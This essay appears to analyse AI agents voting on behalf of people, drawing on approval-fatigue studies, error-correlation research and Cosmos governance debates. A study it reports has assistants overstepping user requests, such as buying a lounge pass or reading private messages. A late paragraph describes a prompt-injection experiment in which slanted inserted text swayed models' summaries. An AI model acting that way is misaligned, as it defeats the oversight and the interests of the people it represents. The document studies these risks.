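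But in the same survey, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer. They can do this because the request names the action. Important votes are harder to spot, since a vote to sell the building and a vote to change the cleaning contract both appear as a "yes" next to a title. Ana could save her attention for the sale only if the notice made clear what was at stake.

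Salerno and colleagues also warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. This warning applies to an agent that learns from its owner's responses. If Ana approves 40 spending votes without reading them, the agent may become more confident that it understands her views on spending and ask her less often, although it has learned nothing about what she wants.

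### Whether people get worse at checking

The tester study covers a single session, and the evidence over longer periods is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

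Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause. They point out that approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But improvements in the agents would produce much the same pattern, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers might sensibly write fewer comments on better code. The 37% approval rate is also far below the 97% for Claude Code's permission requests. Review is a recognised job in these projects, and a reviewer who finds a fault can send the code back, whereas a permission request interrupts someone trying to finish something else.

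Response time isn't a good measure of attention either. The median time between an agent submitting its code and a review arriving rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one, even though the reviewers were commenting less. They may just have had a longer queue. If Ana approves a vote nine hours after receiving the notice, an operator can't conclude that she spent any of that time thinking about it.

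Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using an agent weakens the abilities a person needs to oversee it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has when she needs to step in. An agent's user also wants the task finished, which conflicts with her responsibility to slow it down when something looks wrong.

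The position paper relies on other people's research, mostly on skilled work such as programming. Ana doesn't need practice to know that she likes the building's workshop, but she needs some knowledge of the association's finances to judge whether it can afford to keep the workshop. She used to pick that up by reading proposals. After two years of leaving proposals to her agent, she might read a notice with full attention and still not see what was wrong with the vote.

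### Messages people don't open or don't remember

Field experiments on phone notifications are less discouraging than the research on approvals. In *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications on Usage*, researchers randomly divided 77 users of a stress-management app into three groups. One group received notifications occasionally, one daily, and one when the phone's sensor data indicated a good moment. The daily and sensor-timed groups opened more notifications than the occasional group, but opened about the same share of those they received. Timing notifications by sensor had no meaningful advantage over sending them daily.

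A steady response rate is good for the app, because each extra notification is another chance to get someone to do a breathing exercise. Voting notices aren't interchangeable, because each covers a different vote. If Ana opens 30% of her notices whether she gets two a week or ten, she checks more votes in the busier week but also leaves seven unchecked instead of one or two. The steady rate suggests that daily notices needn't drive people away, but with only 77 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline. Good experiments on the subject are also scarce. *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?*, a report on a later trial, notes that most research on how push notifications interrupt people used small samples, with no random assignment and no control group.

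People who receive more messages may be less likely to remember what each one was about. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) studied 528 doctors, pharmacists, vets and other health workers. They sent everyone outside a control group a public-health message every few months, then telephoned them five to ten days later. Among those who remembered getting a message, each additional message per week from the local health department was associated with 41% lower odds of recalling what the researchers' message was about. If 60% would otherwise have recalled it, 41% lower odds would reduce that to about 47%.

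The researchers didn't control how many other messages people received, which depended largely on whether they had signed up to the health department's mailing lists. Subscribers may differ from other health workers in ways that affect recall. In the interviews, 28% of the people who recognised the real topic only when prompted also claimed to remember a topic the researchers had made up, which is a problem for anyone who plans to ask owners whether they read their notices.

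There is less evidence on bundling messages. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* compares employees at a Dutch financial company who checked their email in three batches a day with colleagues who checked it continuously. The researchers studied interruptions, exhaustion and engagement at work, not whether people judged the contents of a batch more carefully. One of the hospital interviewees wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, instead of having to keep thinking about them. This is a good reason to bundle results that make sense only together, but putting ten unrelated votes in one message doesn't make them easier to judge.

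### One notice per vote or a weekly digest

Ana's association could replace her ten separate notices with one weekly digest. This would interrupt her less often, and she might be more willing to open a message that came only on Sundays. But a digest adds a step, because after opening it she still has to read the item about the sale. As an invented example, suppose she opens 30% of separate notices but 60% of digests, and reads four of the ten items in each digest she opens. She would then look at 30% of her votes with separate notices and 24% with digests. The research above doesn't show which arrangement would work better.

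If she skips a weekly digest, she checks none of that week's votes. If she reads it, she might notice that her agent voted for three fee increases in a row, a pattern she could miss if the notifications arrived on different days. So a digest could make it easier for her to spot a mistaken assumption that affects several votes, but harder to catch a single odd vote.

A weekly digest is too infrequent for a 48-hour override window. If the votes are spread evenly over the week, about 71% of them will have closed before the digest arrives, and some of the others will have only minutes left. To give Ana two days to respond to every item, the association would have to keep each vote open for nine days. Alternatively, the digest could list the votes her agent is set to cast in the coming week. Even then, sending fewer messages doesn't guarantee that people will act on them, as Habermolt's weekly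 email showed.

### Approving a general position

The association could also ask Ana to approve a general position, such as "keep fees low and protect the workshop", and let her agent apply it to many votes. The closest experiment is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge or reading private messages.

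One group had to approve or refuse every action. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. In a third group, a model screened the actions and referred some to the user. The people who set rules received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% among those who reviewed every action.

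Their rules settled very little, because 114 of the 140 were "ask". When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, whereas the group that saw every action approved 40%. If approval fatigue were the cause, they should have approved fewer, since they saw fewer prompts. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan can't test this, and the approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see prompts about it. But the group was also worse at blocking unwanted actions overall, and that result doesn't depend on the comparison. It also appeared among the participants recruited before Yan began assigning people only to the rules group. Those who set rules felt about as much in control as everyone else.

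This supports reviewing actions one at a time over setting broad rules, at least for a short session in which people see every request. It doesn't show that Ana would do better with 520 separate notices a year, and the advantage may well disappear over a longer period, since the testers who had seen 50 or more of Claude Code's prompts caught very little. Setting rules saved hardly any time over 18 actions (129 seconds against 142, a difference that could be due to chance), but people set them only once, so the saving should grow as an agent casts more votes.

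Unlike Yan's rules, a general position states what Ana wants, not when the agent must ask. That makes it more like one of Claude Code's plans, which users were quite willing to reject. The risk is that she approves the position and assumes the votes will follow from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Ana may want low fees and still strongly object when her agent votes to sell the building to reduce them.

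Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would cover before they choose it. A voting agent could do the same by applying the position to five past proposals and asking Ana whether she agrees with the results. If one of those proposals were an earlier attempt to sell the building, she could correct the agent's reading of "keep fees low" before it affected any votes.

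## What uncorrected votes do to a collective result

Uncorrected errors in votes don't always change a decision. A supporter recorded as an opponent cancels out an opponent recorded as a supporter, so the result depends more on how evenly the errors are split between the two sides than on how many there are.

### When mistakes cancel

Let s be the share of people who truly support a proposal, a the share of supporters whose agents vote against it, and b the share of opponents whose agents vote for it. Then:

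recorded support = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

Suppose 51% of a million voters support a proposal. If agents get 10% of the votes wrong on each side, recorded support is 50.8% and the proposal still passes. Equal error rates pull the recorded figure towards 50%, but not past it unless agents are wrong more than half the time.

Now suppose that agents record 4% of supporters as opponents but record all opponents correctly. Recorded support falls to about 49.0% and the proposal fails, even though only 2% of all votes are wrong, rather than 10%.

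If owners correct a share c of these misvotes, recorded support is 51 − 2.04(1 − c) percent. This exceeds 50% only if c is more than about 51%, so at least 10,401 of the 20,400 affected supporters would have to override their agents in time. With the 7.6% correction rate from the five-step example, recorded support would rise only to 49.1%.

The same error can't defeat a proposal that more than about 52.1% of people support, and at 52% support, owners would need to correct only 4% of the misvotes to keep the result from flipping. But some votes are closer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) examined 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and found eight with margins under three points. The narrowest winning share was 50.4%, so recording 1% of the winning votes on the wrong side would have reversed the popular majority.

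Random misvotes also need a large number of voters to cancel out reliably. If 51 of the 100 members of Ana's association wanted to sell the building, and each agent had an independent 10% chance of voting wrongly, the sale would fail about 46% of the time. With the same percentages and a million voters, the chance of a wrong result would be practically zero. In a close decision, any misvotes can therefore change a small association's result, while the main risk to a large electorate is misvotes that favour one side.

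### Why agents make the same mistake

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured how far such errors cancel. They gave two language models the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political interest of Americans who had reported their votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. For 2020, both models got about 15% of individual votes wrong but missed the Democratic share by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. Most of the mistakes cancelled, but an error of 3.1 points can still reverse a 51–49 result.

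The errors cancelled much less within groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models, put the 2020 Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. In an association where 80% of members were men, the same errors would make the overall share almost 8 points too low. A model that looks accurate for a whole country could therefore be badly wrong for a particular town or club.

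Taking a majority vote across five runs didn't correct Claude's mistakes, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99% of respondents. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial community roughly doubled its largest racial error in 2020, although that error concerned a group of only 89 people. Withholding the voter's gender reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but withholding race increased its average error across racial groups by 42%.

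An agent that has its owner's past votes should do better than a model given six facts about her. But these results suggest that an agent with little information about its owner may rely on an exaggerated picture of how people like her vote.

Agents may also share a leaning for or against change. Barmettler gave leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss proposals and asked them to vote. Grok voted for three and Mistral for eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. These weren't misvotes, because the models weren't representing anyone. But if an agent fell back on such a leaning against change when voting for its owner, it would make mistakes mostly for owners who wanted the proposal to pass, and nearly all of those mistakes would push the result toward rejection.

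The language of the question also affected Mistral's votes. Asked in German, it voted yes on 17% of proposals. Asked in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, it refused to answer 42% of the questions and voted yes on 82% of the rest. Six of the other models showed no significant effect of language, so the choice of model can matter a great deal.

Using several companies' models offers less protection against shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard, whereas chance would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)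 reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests shared training data and similar fine-tuning as causes, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Both studies used questions with one right answer for everyone. A vote for the sale can be right for Ana and wrong for her neighbour, so the correlations don't carry over directly to voting. Still, the correlations and the similar opinions of Habermolt's agents are both reasons not to assume that different companies' agents will err independently.

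Agents built on unrelated models can still make the same error because they read the same proposal. If the text describes the sale as a way to protect the workshop and leaves out the tenants' eviction, it will mislead the agents of members who would object to the eviction, and there may be no opposite error to offset this. The proposal's author could also try different wordings on popular models before submitting it. An agent that reads only the official papers won't learn about the eviction, though a human voter might hear about it from a tenant.

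These shared errors weaken a common argument for majority voting. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a large group is very likely to choose correctly if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that AI proxies would be as varied in their thinking as the citizens they represent. A million agents that share one leaning may contribute little more independent judgement than a few would.

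### Who corrects their agent

Even if everyone has the same right to override, people with more time, education or interest in politics will probably use it more. Suppose that agents misrepresent 5% of graduates and 8% of other voters. If graduates correct 40% of these errors and other voters correct 10%, the final error rates are 3% and 7.2%. The other voters' error rate was 1.6 times the graduates' before the corrections and is 2.4 times theirs afterwards.

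Unequal correction can also change the outcome. In the earlier case, 51% support a proposal and agents get 10% of votes wrong on each side. If opponents correct 40% of their misvotes and supporters correct only 10%, recorded support falls from 50.8% to 49.35% and the proposal fails. Every override corrects a wrong vote, and the share of wrong votes falls from 10% to about 7.5%. The result still becomes incorrect, because the errors on the two sides no longer nearly cancel out.

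In American elections, turnout rises with education and income, which is one reason to expect overrides to do the same. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) found that less than 10% of all tokens were used in an average vote in two blockchain organisations, Uniswap and Compound, and that delegates with more tokens behind them voted more often. But those delegates had more influence and perhaps a public role, so they are an imperfect guide to ordinary owners.

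Some people can't override votes cast on their behalf. On Cosmos, customers who keep their coins with an exchange may be unable to vote directly, although the exchange can vote with their stake. The right to override therefore favours people with the skill and confidence to hold their coins without an exchange.

The evidence from pensions is weaker. Madrian and Shea found that automatic enrolment raised participation most among young and low-paid employees. These employees may have been more inclined to keep a default, but their participation was also the lowest beforehand, so it had the most room to rise. In the Swedish choice-blindness experiment, by contrast, politically engaged people were no better than others at noticing altered answers. If the same is true of votes, any advantage engaged owners have would come from opening more notices and acting on them more often, and clearer explanations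 of each vote wouldn't remove it.

Qi and colleagues found that both models underestimated the Democratic share among people with at most a high-school education in all three elections. If these voters also override their agents' votes less often, they would start with more misvotes and correct fewer of them.

### Why someone might ignore a misvote she knows about

Even an owner who has read the notice and seen the mistake may have little reason to fix it. In the example with a million voters, the result changes only if at least 10,401 of the 20,400 affected supporters override their agents. One supporter's override is decisive only if exactly 10,400 others also override. If she expects far fewer or far more to do so, she can expect the same result whether or not she overrides.

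If everyone reasons this way, all 20,400 misvotes stand and the proposal fails, although each of these people knew about the mistake and wanted the proposal to pass. No one could have changed the result by correcting only her own vote. But if an override takes one minute, more than 10,000 people could together have given the majority what it wanted with about 173 hours of work in total.

A single vote is also unlikely to change the result of an ordinary election, but many people vote anyway. They may feel a duty to take part or want to express a view. A default vote could weaken these motives, because an owner may feel that her agent has already done her duty. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) asks whether a person has the time, information and incentives to contest a system's output, as well as the formal power to do so. An operator can supply better information and a longer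 override window, but neither makes a single vote more likely to change the result.

Uncorrected votes do less harm in small groups like Ana's association, partly because a member who spots a mistake can call the others. Those calls may matter more than overriding her own agent's vote.

### Whether a few attentive people can protect the rest

The best reply to the incentive problem is that most people don't need to check. In a 1984 article on the American Congress, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of overseeing government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself inspects a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, so Congress can concentrate on the cases someone has objected to.

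This arrangement works well for shared errors, because one person who discovers the error learns something about thousands of other votes. Even if each of the 20,400 affected supporters had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing the mistake, independently of the others, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. A newspaper, a tenants' group or a rival campaign could then tell the rest. One person who cares about the proposal can therefore raise the alarm, while random sampling can estimate how large the error is.

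The warning still has to lead to a correction. If it only prompts people to override their own votes, more than 10,000 of them must do so before the window closes. A collective veto could suspend the result instead.

Switzerland has a version of such a veto. Under the optional referendum, opponents of a new federal law have 100 days after its official publication to collect 50,000 signatures, a little under 1% of the electorate. If they succeed, a majority of those voting decides whether the law takes effect. Eight cantons can also demand a vote. Since 1874, opponents have forced votes on fewer than one in ten of the laws they could have challenged, and voters have rejected roughly two in five of the laws put to a vote this way.

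A veto that people rarely use can still influence what lawmakers propose. Suppose a parliamentary majority values its preferred law at 100, a compromise that nobody would challenge at 80, and a rejected law at 0, and that voters reject half of the laws that opponents challenge. If the chance of a challenge is q, the preferred law is worth 100(1 − q/2) on average, which is less than 80 when q is above 40%. A majority that expects a 60% chance of a challenge will therefore choose the compromise, and no referendum takes place. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that people look for compromises when others can block a decision. But a lack of challenges may also mean that nobody was paying attention, so a low number of vetoes is as hard to interpret as a low number of overrides.

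The threat works only if lawmakers think opponents can notice the law and organise in time. Unions, parties and business associations can collect 50,000 signatures more easily than people who each lose a little and don't know one another. A collective veto may therefore protect well-organised groups and do little for the poorly represented voters who need it most.

A veto also deters only people who can anticipate it. Someone writing a misleading proposal might write more honestly to avoid one. But the prospect of a veto won't change a model's leaning towards "no", because that leaning isn't a strategy. The company that supplies the model could fix the leaning, but it might lose little if one association reopened one vote.

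The optional referendum can stop a law but can't revive a rejected proposal. Agents with Grok's tendency would mostly produce wrongful rejections, which would leave opponents of the result with no law to challenge. Swiss citizens can put constitutional changes to a vote through a separate procedure, the popular initiative, but it requires 100,000 signatures. An association that lets agents vote should allow members to reopen rejections as well as approvals.

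Reopening a decision also achieves little if the same agents vote on it again by default, since they would probably repeat their mistake. The second vote would need to count only votes that people cast themselves, or the agents would at least need corrected information.

In Cosmos, default votes can decide a collective veto. According to Cosmos' *Concepts*, a proposal fails and its sponsors lose their deposit if more than a third of the vote is for an option called "NoWithVeto". A user-made dashboard on Flipside Crypto attributes the defeat of proposal 82 to this rule. But validators can cast inherited votes for that option, so a few of them could block a proposal on behalf of thousands of people who never objected to it. Agents shouldn't be able to join a collective veto by default if it is meant to protect people from default votes.

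### Capping inherited votes on Cosmos

Another approach is to give default votes less weight. Members of the Cosmos Hub, the main blockchain in the Cosmos family, have discussed limiting how many inherited votes any one validator can use. Votes that delegators cast themselves, and votes based on a validator's own stake, would still count in full.

The earlier proposal, *[LAST CALL] CHIPs signaling phase : Validator Vote Power Cap*, suggested capping each validator's inherited votes at 2% or 3% of all voting power. Its sponsors said that the ten largest validators held 47.39% of voting power and that a 2% cap would reduce this to around 20%, excluding the validators' own stake. If a validator's inherited votes made up 10% of all voting power, a 3% cap would reduce each passive delegator's stake to 30% of its normal weight.

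One participant objected that the cap could paralyse the system. A proposal needs a quorum of 40% of voting power, and a 2% cap would have removed 7.34 percentage points of participation by large validators that voted regularly. Of the last ten proposals, four had already missed the quorum and only one had exceeded it by more than 7.34 points. The participant suggested applying the cap to the result but not to the quorum.

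A 2026 draft, *[SIGNALING] [DRAFT] Introduce a Validator Governance Vote Power Cap*, adopts this separation and raises the cap to 5%. If 300 million coins were eligible to vote, a validator with 20 million in inherited votes would add all of them to the quorum but only 15 million to the result. Critics replied that only three validators exceeded 5% and two of them, the exchanges Coinbase and Upbit, had never voted, so the cap would only reduce the third, Kiln, from 5.42% to 5%. Defenders pointed out that the exchanges might start voting. An operator could also escape the cap by splitting its stake among several validators. Someone who works for a digital wallet warned that two different totals would confuse users.

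A quorum is supposed to show that enough people took part, but inherited votes let one validator's decision count as the participation of everyone who delegated to it. If every citizen had an AI agent and default votes counted towards the quorum, turnout would be 100% even if nobody had read the proposal. If default votes didn't count, proposals might fail because people trusted their agents and didn't vote themselves. *Cosmos Hub Validator Call* (2026) estimates that about 38% of active voting power has never taken part, so a stricter quorum rule would be hard to meet.

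Excluding default votes from the quorum could also reward people for not voting themselves. Helius' *Solana Governance*, a company's blog post, reports that participants in one Solana vote withheld their votes to keep a proposal below its quorum. If default votes counted toward the quorum, such a boycott would fail unless people told their agents not to vote. A separate, lower quorum for votes that people cast themselves would show some real participation, but opponents could boycott that too.

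A cap on each agent would do nothing in Ana's association, because each agent casts only one vote. The association would have to cap the combined votes of agents that use the same model. If one model cast 60% of all votes and the cap was 20%, each of its votes would count for a third. This would limit the damage from that model's mistakes, but it would also reduce the voting weight of every owner it had represented correctly. Those owners could regain a full vote by voting themselves, which would again favour people with time to spare. Members who switched to another company's agent might still not escape the shared error.

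A contributor to *[DISCUSSION] TOP 20 Validators/Validators votes* proposed changing who votes when a holder doesn't. A delegate she had chosen for governance would vote in her place, and her validator would vote only if the delegate didn't either, probably just on technical matters. This default would fit holders' views better, provided they choose a delegate.

### AI votes only for people who abstain

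Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI Voting*, tested a narrower role for AI votes, in which AI would represent only people who intend to take part but face a barrier such as poor digital skills, low engagement or distrust of institutions. Everyone else would vote in person or not at all.

The case for having AI agents vote for abstainers is strongest when abstainers' views differ from voters'. Suppose that 60% of people vote and 49% of them support a proposal, while 54% of the other 40% support it. Overall support is 51%, but the proposal fails if only the voters are counted. If agents vote for all the abstainers and wrongly record 4% of the supporters among them as opponents, recorded support is about 50.1% and the proposal passes. The agents improve the result even though all their mistakes count against the proposal. If they misrecorded 5% of these supporters, the proposal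 would fail.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the idea on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose among 33 local projects. They removed the votes of people whose survey answers suggested they were likely to abstain, and replaced them with a language model's predictions. Predictions for low-engagement voters recovered up to 50% more of the agreement lost to abstention than predictions for randomly chosen people did.

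The agents were nevertheless poor at predicting individual ballots. Their choices in the real Aarau vote matched people's own by only 5.2% on the study's measure, compared with 82.3% in American presidential elections. Part of the good collective result came from Aarau's counting method, which divides the budget equally among voters and tends to fund many cheap projects. Even with 80% of voters missing and no AI votes to replace them, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. A yes-or-no vote on selling a building lacks this protection. The models are also old, and the simulated abstainers were people who had in fact voted, so real abstainers may be harder to predict.

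Majumdar and colleagues exclude people who abstain deliberately, since an AI vote would override their decision to stay out. In a real election, an operator couldn't tell from a missing ballot whether someone was boycotting the vote or couldn't use the website. A survey could ask people whether they had wanted to vote, but those with poor digital skills or little trust in institutions would probably be the least likely to answer.

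## Confirmation thresholds and when an agent should ask first

An owner can override a default vote only after her agent has cast it, but the agent could prevent some misvotes by asking her first. A confirmation threshold is a rule for when an agent must ask before voting. Buterin proposes that the agent should ask when it is unsure how its owner would vote and the issue is important.

BeTrueCore, another project, replied to Vitalik Buterin in *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. It accepts his diagnosis of low turnout but proposes that people cast every vote themselves, with cryptography to keep their votes private. An agent that asked its user about every vote would work in much the same way, and would bring back the workload that made people stop voting. A confirmation threshold is useful only if it selects the votes where asking the user helps.

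### A rule for asking

Buterin's two conditions can pull in different directions. Slight doubt about selling the association's building may deserve a question more than serious doubt about the cleaning contract. One way to combine the conditions is to have the agent ask when

p·L·r·d > k

where p is the chance of a misvote, L is the loss if there is one, r is the chance that the owner replies in time, d is the chance that her reply corrects the misvote, and k is the cost of asking. The left side is the loss that a question can be expected to prevent.

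Keeping the building is worth $1,000 to Ana. As calculated earlier, a misvote for the sale costs her about $80 on average if the other members are evenly divided, and about $13 if each has a 60% chance of supporting the sale. Suppose p is 30%, she replies half the time, and her reply corrects a misvote 80% of the time. Asking her then has a 12% chance of preventing a misvote, which saves her an average of $9.60 if the others are evenly divided and $1.56 if they lean toward the sale. If answering takes $2 worth of her time, the agent should ask only when the others are evenly divided.

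With a million voters, L is less than $1 by this calculation, and the agent would never ask. But an operator could count the loss to everyone. If the outcome Ana favours is worth an average of $10 to each of a million people, and her vote has a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the result, a misvote costs an expected $8,000 and almost any doubt justifies a question. So whoever chooses whose losses to count in effect sets how often the agents ask.

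The formula leaves out the chance that Ana replaces a correct vote with a wrong one. If f is the probability of that when she replies, the agent should ask when

r·L·[p·d − (1 − p)·f] > k

With d at 80% and f at 2%, asking does more harm than good on average when p is below about 2.4%. The formula overstates the benefit of asking because it counts corrections of misvotes that Ana would have overridden anyway. But it also leaves out what the agent learns from her answer, which may improve many later votes, so a new agent should ask more often than the formula suggests.

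### What an operator can measure

The reply rate is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because the operator can count replies. The operator can also estimate p from the blind checks described earlier, but these give the error rate for a class of votes, and Ana's agent needs the chance of an error on one particular vote.

An operator can't tell how accurate its own agents are without testing them, because published results vary widely. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the answers of AI models built to imitate particular people had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those people's own answers. The same paper cites a study, based on two-hour interviews, in which the models matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey.

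L depends on what the owner cares about, so she would have to supply it, perhaps by rating subjects from trivial to vital. The operator can time how long she takes to answer a question, which is part of k, but it can't easily tell whether the question made her less willing to answer the next one.

In ordinary use, nobody can observe d. If Ana changes a vote after a question, the operator sees the change but doesn't know whether she would stand by it after studying the proposal. Experiments give only a rough idea of d. When asked about unwanted actions in Yan's permissions experiment, one group refused almost twice the share that another did. An operator that assumed d was 80% when it was actually 40% would value every question at twice what it was worth, even if it had measured everything else carefully.

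### Why questions compete for attention

As an invented example, suppose Ana's agent has 50 votes to cast. If it asks her only about the five it is least sure of, 40% of which would be misvotes, and she answers 80% of the questions, her replies cover 1.6 misvotes on average (5 × 0.4 × 0.8). If it asks about all 50, 15% of which would be misvotes, and she answers only 20% because there are so many, her replies cover 1.5 misvotes on average (50 × 0.15 × 0.2). When asked about every vote, she answers ten questions instead of four, but her replies cover slightly fewer misvotes.

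The result depends on how steeply Ana's reply rate falls. Fifty questions would do better than five if she answered more than about 21% of them, and would result in six misvotes if she still answered 80%. A steep fall isn't inevitable, since users of the stress-management app opened about the same share of notifications however many they received. But even if Ana kept replying, d could fall instead of r because she might read less carefully, as Claude Code's testers seemed to do after dozens of prompts.

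Every extra question therefore has a drawback, even if we ignore the time Ana spends answering. If a sixth question lowered her reply rate from 80% to 75% for all six, it would be worth sending only if it had at least a 13% chance of concerning a misvote. The cost k should include the lower reply rate on the other questions.

An operator could instead give each agent a budget, such as five questions a month, to use on the votes where asking would prevent the most loss. Habermolt's weekly email is in effect a budget of one a week, although it arrives after the agent has acted. Important votes don't arrive evenly, so Ana's agent would have to vote on some of them without asking in a busy month, and would ask about the cleaning contract in a quiet one. Letting it carry unused questions forward would help.

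### What could trigger a question

The agent's confidence is the most direct trigger because it is an estimate of p for the current vote. Other triggers don't require the agent to assess itself.

An owner could list subjects on which the agent must always ask, such as property and fees. ExxonMobil's programme similarly lets shareholders exclude contested board elections and mergers from their standing instruction. Such a list is easy to understand, but someone or something has to decide which subject a proposal belongs to. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools into categories so that a user's rules could apply to them. When a rule banned a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools from 14% to 11% but raised needless interruptions from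 4% to 7%. The model had therefore miscategorised most of the missed tools with high confidence. A rule about property might similarly miss a proposal to "restructure the association's assets".

A threshold based on stakes could require the agent to ask the member before voting on any spending above $5,000. A committee could avoid this by splitting a $50,000 project into ten $5,000 proposals. The amount is also a poor guide to what matters to a particular member. A $900 ramp may matter more to someone who uses a wheelchair than a $20,000 boiler.

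The association could also add up the votes the agents intend to cast and, if the margin is narrow, have the agents ask their owners. Owners would then be asked mainly when one vote is most likely to matter. But if the agents share an error that turns a 51–49 majority for the sale into a 60–40 majority against it, the vote won't look close and no owner will be asked. Anyone who saw the provisional count would also know which votes were worth trying to influence.

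Manipulation may also be easiest in those cases. Gudiño-Rosero tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or slanted text in the material a model reads. The models were summarising a group's opinions, and one inserted comment supporting a proposal changed 79% of the ambiguous summaries to agreement, compared with 58% of those that had expressed disagreement. The experiment didn't involve votes, but it gives people another reason to look at close questions themselves.

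Finally, the agent could ask when its vote would conflict with its owner's past votes. The yellow warning light in Grandi's story flags this kind of conflict, but it only appears beside the vote, and Sylvia can ignore it. The check should use only votes that the owner cast personally. If it also used default votes that she never corrected, an agent that repeated the same mistake would look consistent. The check can't help with new subjects, where the agent has no earlier votes to compare and is probably most likely to be wrong.

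A list of subjects that always require confirmation is the best of these as a minimum, because it still works when the agent is confidently wrong. The operator could then use the agent's confidence to decide which of the remaining votes also need confirmation.

### Whether agents are unsure at the right times

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Owners should agree with 80% of the votes to which it assigns 80% confidence. A fixed threshold needs calibrated numbers, but a budget only needs the agent to rank doubtful votes above safe ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that many methods of correcting a model's confidence afterwards rescale the numbers without changing their order. These methods could improve a threshold, but an agent with a budget would still choose the same votes to ask about.

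Researchers have asked models how sure they are about another person's preferences since at least *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). The closest test of a confirmation threshold is in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025), which built digital twins of 88 people with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each person answered questions about their background and completed three surveys on social and political issues. The twin then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. If the model gave its chosen answer a probability above 75%, the twin answered for the person. Otherwise, the system asked them. People later answered the questions the twin had handled, before seeing its answers.

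| | Twin answered | System asked the person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 51.1% | 48.9% |
| Twin's mean confidence | 88.8% | 51.0% |
| Mean error of the twin's prediction, in points | 0.97 | 1.47 |

The twins were more accurate when they were more confident, but using confidence to choose which questions people answered had only a modest benefit. It removed about 59% of the twins' total error, compared with about 49% if the same number of questions had been chosen at random.

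The confidence figures were also far too high to take literally. If 88.8% of the twins' answers had matched exactly, the mean error couldn't have been above 0.67 points, even with every other answer at the wrong end of the scale, but it was 0.97. Some of the difference may come from people who wouldn't have given the same answer twice. Twins might also do better on a yes-or-no vote, because one whose output is split between "agree" and "strongly agree" would still vote the right way.

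Political views may be among the easier ones for an agent to infer. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) had two models guess people's political alignment from their posts and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Accuracy rose with confidence and was above 0.8 out of 1 in the most confident group. However, an agent that knows Ana's political alignment still can't be sure how she would vote on a building.

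Newer models still make confident mistakes. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot in which GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 multiple-choice legal questions, some with no correct option. It chose an option for 60% of those, and its stated confidence in its wrong choices averaged 91%. Having it abstain when its confidence was below 90% removed many of the errors, but finding a workable cut-off required questions with known answers. For a voting agent, the equivalent is votes its owner has cast without its help.

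A confidence threshold that works for one subject may fail for another. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), four models recommended products and other items from different catalogues. Depending on the model and catalogue, between 39% and 99% of the recommended items existed, but average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100. The models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys. If a voting agent behaved like this, it might be about 80% confident on both housing policy and drainage contracts while being right far more often about one than the other. A threshold of 75% would then let it vote on both without asking.

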